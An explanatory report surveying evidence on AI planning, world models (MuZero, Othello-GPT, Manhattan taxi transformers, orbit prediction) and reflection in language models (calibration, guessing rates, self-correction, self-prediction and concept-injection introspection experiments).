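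A system can also plan correctly and then not follow the plan. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 chess puzzles in which the Leela network finds the winning move partway through its calculation and then chooses another. Its look-ahead works normally in these positions, but 87% of the solutions involve sacrificing a piece, and the last stages of the network favour safe moves. When the researchers pushed the network's internal numbers away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who saw only the moves would conclude that the network hadn't looked far enough ahead.

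The mistakes in TasteVal look more like planning failures in the ordinary sense. The best human experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom dropped an idea halfway through. Neither memory nor the length of its answers seems to explain this. It left out the step it needed to judge which later results to trust, although noticing the need for that step is partly a matter of reflection.

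More deliberation may help. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then commonly wrote down the result it expected before an experiment and the conditions under which it would stop early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement.

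## World modelling: what it is and what the evidence shows

Planning depends on a world model, the internal representation that a system uses to predict how its environment will change.

Researchers use the term for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. To judge a system, it helps to separate three abilities. Take someone waiting for a lift on the ground floor of an office, who can see only the floor number above the door:

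- Predicting the next observation. The display has shown 6, 5 and 4, so they expect 3.
- Representing the state behind the observations. They work out that the lift is on its way down and that somebody on the second floor has probably called it.
- Answering what would happen under an action not taken. They know that the lift would be here by now if they had pressed the button a minute earlier.

Planning depends mostly on the third, because a planner compares many actions and takes only one of them.

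Go hardly tests world modelling, because the rules are already a perfect model of how the board changes. Only the opponent's choices are unknown, and AlphaZero handled those by assuming that the opponent chooses moves the same way it does.

### MuZero: a model just good enough to choose moves

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, had to learn what its moves do. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, all of them neural networks:

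1. The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰.
2. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
3. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, meaning how well the game is likely to go from there: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

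To simulate a line of play, MuZero applies h once to the real position, then g once for each simulated move, and uses f to evaluate each hidden state. Its tree search uses these results where AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has already played. It computes the hidden state at the start, then runs g five times with the moves it actually made. At each step, training compares three predictions with what happened:

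l = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the points actually received. The value target is the final result in board games and, in Atari games, the points from the next few steps plus an estimate of the rest. The policy target is the move probabilities that the search produced, as in AlphaGo Zero. All three networks learn together.

This formula doesn't reward MuZero for reconstructing the board, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or good moves. MuZero can't draw the position three moves from now. It therefore lacks the first ability, at least in any form that people can inspect, but it has a version of the third because it estimates how moves it never plays would turn out.

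MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The best earlier program, which used no model, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. Training took 20 billion frames per game, or over ten years of continuous play. A version designed to need less practice trained on about 39 days of play per game and had a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier program given the same amount.

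The scores alone don't show that the model was accurate. A test that varied the search time is better evidence. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds in Go, it still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. If MuZero's predictions had gone wrong after a few moves, the longer search should have led it to worse moves.

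In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate in these games. The model and search still mattered during training, because a version that learned Ms. Pac-Man without them improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

Besides the scores and the practice, MuZero got a list of legal moves, but only for the real position. It learned to ignore illegal moves in imagined positions because such moves never occurred in its games. Its designers didn't apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker.

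### A board that nobody described

MuZero's designers built in a component for a world model. Language models have no such component, and many people suspect that they only learn which words tend to follow which. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Othello, a game on an 8 by 8 board in which players trap lines of enemy discs to flip them to their own colour.

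Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to predict the next legal move in Othello from games written as plain lists of squares, such as E3, D3, C4. Its training data didn't show the board or include any information about disc colours or flipping. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games.

The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained a new copy. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

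They then used a probe, a small program like the one used on the Leela chess network, to predict from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. A simple linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex one got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The comparison with the untrained network matters because a powerful enough probe might work out the board from the list of moves instead of finding it in the network.

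Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this board. They altered the internal numbers until the probe's reading of one square changed, then checked whether the model's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the new board. Over 1,000 positions, the model made an average of 0.12 wrong predictions, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For another 1,000 positions that legal play can't produce, the average was 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because no training game could have contained those positions.

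Later work strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network didn't store the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it did, if the probe classifies discs by whether they belong to the player to move instead of by colour, as in the first probes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

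So a model trained to predict sequences can learn to represent the state behind them. But Othello is an easy case, because its state fits into 64 squares and millions of random games illustrate the rules thoroughly.

### Good routes from a bad map?

Making legal moves is also a weak test of world modelling. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players keep dropping discs until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

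They proposed two stricter tests, called compression and distinction. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different situations, the model finds the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-east. The real street network had 4,580 intersections. One model learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and one from random wandering. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones:

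| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. By the usual standards, all three models seemed to have learned Manhattan's street map. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

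Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even for the third model, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other roads. Occasional mistakes couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes as often as the model made them, the map came out much closer to the real one.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) challenges that conclusion. It reports that the third model does contain a highly faithful internal map of Manhattan. Changing the map also changes the routes in the expected way, so the model uses it. The bad turns come from the mechanisms that locate and guide the model on its map. Someone with a perfect street map who has lost track of where they are will give equally strange directions, and nobody could reconstruct the map from those directions.

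That is a good correction, but it applies only to the model trained on random wandering, which already handled detours well. The other two models were trained on routes with almost no wrong turns, so they had little chance to learn what follows one. Detours test whether a model knows this, so they test the third ability, predicting what would happen after an action you wouldn't have taken.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The model trained on random games coped almost perfectly when they forced odd moves on it, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both cases there was also much more random data, which may explain part of the difference. Quantity can't explain all of it, because training on ten times as many nearly shortest routes gave no better results than training on the shortest ones. Models trained on expert behaviour seem to learn to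 imitate it without learning much about how the world works.

The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and the reconstructed map was visibly closer to Manhattan's.

The same gap between performance and consistency appeared in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues allowed only one answer. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, so it often treated two sets of clues differently even though both allowed the same seatings. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

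### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

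They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it further on a small number of examples of a new quantity, the force on each planet. A system that already represented masses and distances should have needed very few, because Newton's law is simple:

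F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers trained it on a larger set of forces and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. For one group of solar systems, the search found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of the five groups. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the task was possible.

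The team also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path and the force on it at ten points, without saying the numbers were forces. Most of their guesses for the other points were poor. These models could certainly have recited Newton's law, so they failed to recognise when to use it. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well out of date.

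Vafa and colleagues' Othello results suggest that such systems instead learn only as much about the board as they need to predict the next move. After further training to draw the board, one model often got discs wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. MuZero is designed to do much the same, which is efficient for the task it was trained on but can leave out information needed for others.

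Vafa and colleagues describe these systems as collections of rules of thumb for particular tasks. Even so, at least some of those rules carried over to a new task. When the transformer learned to identify which player had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. One problem was that the original experiment divided each spatial coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated label, so the transformer had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and the resulting distortion in how it represented distance made it hard to find a law that depends on distance.

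Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, and added random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The transformer then predicted orbits well but still didn't settle on Newton's law. The remaining difference was how much of the past it could see:

| Positions the transformer could see | How well its internal numbers gave the force (R²) | How well they gave the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
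|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the transformer fitted an ellipse and continued it, like Kepler. It couldn't do this with only the latest two positions, and instead represented the force, like Newton. Fitting an ellipse gave better predictions because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

This shows that transformers can represent Newtonian forces. But the researchers knew that the next position depends only on the previous two, and they built this into the set-up. That was a large hint, which a system investigating an unknown law wouldn't get.

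Whether the ellipse counts as a failure depends on what it is used for. It is an excellent model for predicting where Mars will be in March. It can't predict what would happen if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, because it describes the orbit's shape but not how the orbit depends on the Sun's mass. The training data included no such cases, so nothing in training favoured the deeper model.

### Must a general agent have a world model?

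These experiments study particular systems, but a theorem from Google DeepMind covers every system that meets certain conditions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that reaches a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of the world. Such an agent therefore can't work the way Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991. He argued that a robot can behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it, because the world is its own best model.

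They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what each action does never change.
- The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.
- Goals consist of up to n sub-goals in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.
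- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. By giving the agent suitable goals and watching what it does, anyone can then produce an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering choices. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on some unknown share of pushes. The robot can pursue either of two goals, and its first step, left or right, commits it to one:

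1. Step left, then push the door on 100 occasions and have it open at most r times.
2. Step right, then push the door on 100 occasions and have it open more than r times.

If the door opens on 30% of pushes, stepping right is much the better choice when r is 10, and stepping left is better when r is 90. The experimenter repeats the question with larger values of r and notes where the robot switches from right to left. It will switch at around 30, which gives P as about 0.3, without the experimenter looking inside the robot or touching the door. A less capable robot switches less precisely, which is why the error depends on δ.

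For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error below 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and below about 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small errors add up.

A second theorem shows that nobody can extract a world model from the choices of an agent that is good only at goals it must reach in a single step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Brooks's argument could therefore still partly hold, since it was about robots that react from moment to moment. Both theorems assume an agent with many different goals, so they don't cover Go programs such as AlphaZero, which has only one.

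Richens and colleagues tried their method on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

Two of those assumptions are unrealistic, because people and machines rarely see everything and many programs choose at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement required. Agents that randomise must still learn their environment, although the guaranteed estimate is less accurate.

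The theorem is about information in the agent's choices. Despite what the title might suggest, it doesn't show that the agent has a separate internal model or uses one to plan, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. A table listing the right action for every goal, much like Ned Block's lookup machine, would meet the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could extract the probabilities from it, even though the table wouldn't predict anything. Like Block's table, it would be too large to build, so a real agent presumably stores the information more compactly, but this is a practical argument that goes beyond the theorem.

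An agent can also meet the conditions and still be badly wrong about an event that happens once in ten thousand times. Such an error could be dangerous if the event is a gas leak.

The theorem may be most useful for the limit it places on general agents. If a generally competent agent must contain an accurate world model, building the agent is at least as hard as learning the model. No agent can therefore be reliable over long sequences of steps in an environment that nobody can predict well, such as a currency market.

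### Systems trained to model environments

If a world model is unavoidable, developers might as well build one on purpose. Three well-known projects do this in quite different ways.

The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn to compress what they see into a small internal state and to predict the next state and reward. MuZero uses its model to search before each move, whereas Dreamer uses its model mainly to practise, and then acts from habit without searching ahead. The third version, from 2023, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes a long series of steps such as making tools. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned entirely from recordings and practised only in its own model. It also collected diamonds, though in a small share of attempts.

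V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video. It predicts hidden parts of a video in a compressed, abstract form, so it doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. This resembles MuZero's approach of keeping only what matters, but the training target comes from the video rather than a game score. Video alone doesn't show what would happen if the viewer acted, so Meta added under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including the arm's movements. The system could then plan by predicting the results of different movements and choosing the one whose result best matched a picture of the goal. It picked up and moved objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

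Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or a program can walk around in. It generates 24 frames per second, each depending on what the user just did, and its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. A realistic picture can still be wrong about things that matter, such as whether a shelf would hold a box. The taxi experiments suggest a better check than looking at the picture, which is to leave a room, come back by another route, and see whether the same doors are there and lead to the same places.

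*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that the distinction between predicting the world and choosing what to do in it is less clear in newer "world-action models". For a planner, that distinction matters less than whether the predictions are accurate for actions that nobody recorded.

### Is predicting text enough?

LeCun has argued for years that predicting text won't produce adequate world models. He makes three main arguments.

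The first is about the amount of data. In talks, he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about two million bytes per second through the eyes. That comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text that a large language model learns from, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

The second is that people don't write down what everybody knows. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

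His third argument is that errors add up, much as occasional slips do in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. If each word has a small chance of introducing an error that can't be corrected later, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues take it as a reminder that language alone isn't sufficient for intelligence. They prefer systems that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, and consider world models useful for planning and for handling new tasks without extra training.

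The best reply is that text comes from the world, so predicting it well can require a model of the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Othello-GPT is the clearest demonstration. It was trained only on the names of squares, but the games were played on a board, and modelling the board turned out to be the best way to predict the moves. LeCun's example also counts against his argument, because language models soon answered the question about the table correctly. People may never have written down that exact fact, but they have written a lot about similar things, such as trays, carts and tablecloths.

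Reasoning models routinely notice and repair their mistakes, which the error argument assumes they can't do. If each word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, GPT-5 would have been very unlikely to write its correct plan of 1,729 steps.

The argument about data holds up better, though not as a general claim about text. A byte of video usually carries less new information than a byte of text, since most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier. But text does lack detail about touch, force and exact shape, and V-JEPA 2's robot arm needed recordings of real movements to be useful. LeCun is probably right about systems meant to unload a dishwasher, but results so far count against him for systems meant to prove theorems or write software.

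The disagreement is also getting harder to test, because few leading models now learn from text alone. They train on images and practise with tools that respond to their actions. The taxi results suggest that this practice may matter as much as the images. Most writing records what people did and what happened as a result, like a collection of sensible routes across Manhattan. A model that writes code and runs it also learns what happens after a mistake.

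## Reflection: what it is and what the evidence shows

A system with a good world model can still misjudge how far to trust it. A driver may know a city well and still take the wrong exit at the same roundabout every week without noticing the pattern. The driver lacks reflection. Reflection means assessing one's own knowledge, reasoning or behaviour and using that assessment to change what one does.

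### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call reflection metacognition. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided it into two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list of French words, and the meta-level holds a simplified model of the object level's progress. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, as when a student senses that she has learned the word for "window" but not the word for "squirrel". Control is the flow back down, as when she studies "squirrel" for ten more minutes, switches from rereading to testing herself, or decides to stop.

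Monitoring and control can fail separately. A student may know that she hasn't learned a word but stop studying anyway, or she may study all evening but practise the wrong words because she misjudges which ones she knows. Nelson and Narens's scheme resembles the reflective layers that Sloman and Minsky proposed for machines, but it came from experiments on human memory.

For machines, it helps to test four abilities separately, because doing well on one of them is little guarantee of doing well on the others:

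- Knowing what one knows, which means telling the questions one can answer from the ones one can't.
- Finding and correcting one's own errors.
- Reporting one's own internal states, such as what led to an answer.
- Changing one's own methods when they don't suit the job.

Knowing what one knows and reporting internal states are forms of monitoring. Changing methods is a form of control, though it is hard to do well without monitoring. Correcting errors requires both monitoring and control.

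None of this requires consciousness. A smoke alarm that chirps when its battery is low monitors itself in a very small way, but few people would call it conscious. Tests of these four abilities can't show whether any AI system has experiences.

### Why AlphaGo's win estimate doesn't count

AlphaGo's value network took in an arrangement of stones and estimated the chance of winning from that position. The estimate was about the board, though it looks a bit like self-assessment. The network had no separate output for how reliable the estimate was.

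When AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 50%, the position could have been finely balanced and judged very well, or so strange that the estimate was worthless. A player with some self-knowledge would treat these cases differently. The only thing AlphaGo did along these lines was search for longer when its two ways of ranking moves disagreed.

DeepMind trained the value network on self-play games, so its estimate did depend on how well AlphaGo played. But the estimate assumed this level of play, and the network never assessed it. The same was true of KataGo, whose estimated chance of winning stayed high during the ring attacks.

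### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. One common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right:

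| System | Confidence | Correct | Calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 questions, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0 | 0.165 |
| B | 90% on all of them | 75 | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| C | 75% on all of them | 75 | 0 | 0.188 |

B is overconfident. C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so it can't help someone decide which answers to double-check. The last column shows the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A scores best on this measure because it is calibrated and is also more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right.

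Even A might not be examining itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that confidence can correlate with accuracy without any self-monitoring. Someone who is 90% sure of every short sum and 50% sure of every long one may be fairly well calibrated while judging only the length of each sum.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested three early language models, including GPT-2, and found that their probabilities were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, later found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions came in the right format.

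They also tested two kinds of self-assessment. In one, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. In the other, they trained models to estimate whether they knew the answer before proposing one. That estimate rose when the model was given a relevant document, as it should, since the document makes the question easier to answer. The ability to make these estimates carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where calibration was weaker. This gap is significant because general intelligence includes coping with tasks the system wasn't prepared for.

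### How often leading models guess

Calibration matters in practice when a model has to decide whether to answer at all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge on which models can decline to answer. It reports what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

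So the rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right, and is the share of those where it gave a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know". In the fall of 2026, the two lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A year earlier, Google's models were among the worst. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of 40 models but still guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The firm that runs the benchmark has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this should have little effect on the guessing rate, which excludes questions answered correctly.

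Knowing a lot and knowing one's limits are clearly different things. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out roughly how two of the leading models behaved:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
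| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable answers more of the test questions correctly than any other model, but Carbon has the best net score because it is much more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

A model with good self-knowledge can still have a high guessing rate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions and is 95% sure of its answer on 60 of them, 60% sure on 20 and 10% sure on the rest. A right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so answering raises its expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. It therefore answers 80 questions and gets 69 right and 11 wrong. Its guessing rate is 35%, because it answered 11 of the 31 questions it didn't get right. Declining the 20 questions it was 60% sure of would cut the rate to 7% but lower the net score from 58 to 54.

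The rate therefore reflects both self-knowledge and willingness to guess, and developers can lower it just by training a model to decline more often. Argon may be an example, since it guesses less than Carbon but has a lower net score. But Fable's 69% is hard to explain as sensible risk-taking. It answered most of the questions it was going to get wrong, and a model that could identify those questions would have scored higher by declining them.

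Web search is of limited help because a model has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

### Correcting one's own errors

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to check their own answers to reasoning problems without any outside feedback. The models struggled to improve, and checking sometimes made their answers worse.

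It may seem odd that checking can do harm, but the arithmetic makes it easy. If a is the share of answers that were right to begin with, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

A model that starts at 90% accuracy, fixes 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones drops to 88.5%, because it has nine times as many right answers to break as wrong ones to fix. It would have to fix 45% of its mistakes to break even. Outside feedback can prevent this loss. If a program tells the model which answers are wrong, the model can leave the right ones alone, so the review can only help.

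Reasoning models get a lot of practice at going back over their steps during reinforcement learning. Going back over a step earns a reward only if the final answer is right, so training should both raise f and lower b. GPT-5's correct 1,729-step plan suggests that the training has worked, at least for problems with exact rules. It is less clear how much of the skill carries over to problems without exact rules, such as writing a business plan.

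### The dispute over the "aha moment"

R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, seemed to discover self-correction on its own. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had learned only to predict text, with rewards for correct answers in a set format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the model's answers became longer and more accurate, and that DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which the model began to reconsider what it had already written. It typically did this with words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

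The finished model, R1, is poor evidence for such a discovery, so the dispute is about R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of humanlike thinking, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the text-prediction model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 500 mathematics problems. Even before this training, the model produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes attempts to repeat the training. In one, researchers saw self-reflection as early as "epoch 0", the very start of training. In another, a model learned to correct itself in complex ways without using the humanlike tone.

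The latest work mostly supports the same conclusion. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" back through a model's earlier training and argues that reinforcement learning inherits it. The paper also reports contrary evidence, including a study in which self-checking seemed to emerge from reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). But that study didn't measure how often the model used self-checking phrases before reinforcement learning.

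R1-Zero probably didn't invent reflection, but this matters less than people claimed, because a habit of checking learned from others can prevent as many mistakes as an invented one. It matters more whether the reconsidering works. Counting the word "wait" can't settle that, because a model may reconsider mostly when it is struggling, and those answers would then often be wrong even if reconsidering helped. A better test would be to insert a mistake into the model's reasoning and see whether the model finds and repairs it.

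### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can describe itself accurately without looking inward. For example, it may say that it is a language model because it learned this from its training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) searched for self-knowledge that couldn't have come from training data, using questions about what a model would do.

For example, they would ask a model to suppose it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and to give the second letter of its completion. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply straight away, without writing out any reasoning. The experiment then went like this:

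1. Train a model, such as Llama 70B, on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behaviour.
2. Train a different model, such as GPT-4o, on the same kind and number of questions about Llama's behaviour.
3. Ask both to predict Llama's behaviour on types of task that neither saw in this training.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. If the answers came only from the training examples, Llama should have had no advantage. GPT-4o likewise predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap in predicting Llama, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

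Two further results make this more convincing. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, though they had not trained it on questions about the change. The models could also partly predict how varied their own answers were. If a model asked for an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". Training Llama to predict its own behaviour cut its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while the other model trained to predict Llama's behaviour had an average error of 21.3.

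The models' ability to predict their own behaviour was narrow. They couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, or the length of a long reply. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change their answer when a user asked if they were sure. Llama predicted this about itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

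Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the second letter. This fits the failures, since a whole story is too long to work out in an instant. It also makes the result less impressive, because a model could predict its answer this way without learning why it gives that answer, just as you can find out whether you would laugh at a joke by hearing it, without learning why you find it funny. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in their training or design. Having each model predict the other rules out the simplest version, that one model is better at predicting, but a model may still find its own habits easier to learn than another model's.

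### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a more direct method, which was to change a model's internal state and see whether it noticed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that first appeared in 2025. They work roughly like this:

1. Record the model's internal numbers as it is about to answer a request to talk about a certain word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The remainder roughly represents dust.
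2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it on some trials.
3. Add the numbers for dust partway through its calculation, or on control trials add nothing.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, and if so, what the thought is about.

To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and it had to name the concept. Without the requirement on order, it could have inferred the injection from reading its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, which is statistically consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

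In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high injection strengths, it lost track of the task and talked only about the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier processing, the model accepted the word as its own. So the model seems to check what it was representing earlier. This check could be useful, but researchers can fool the model by altering those earlier representations.

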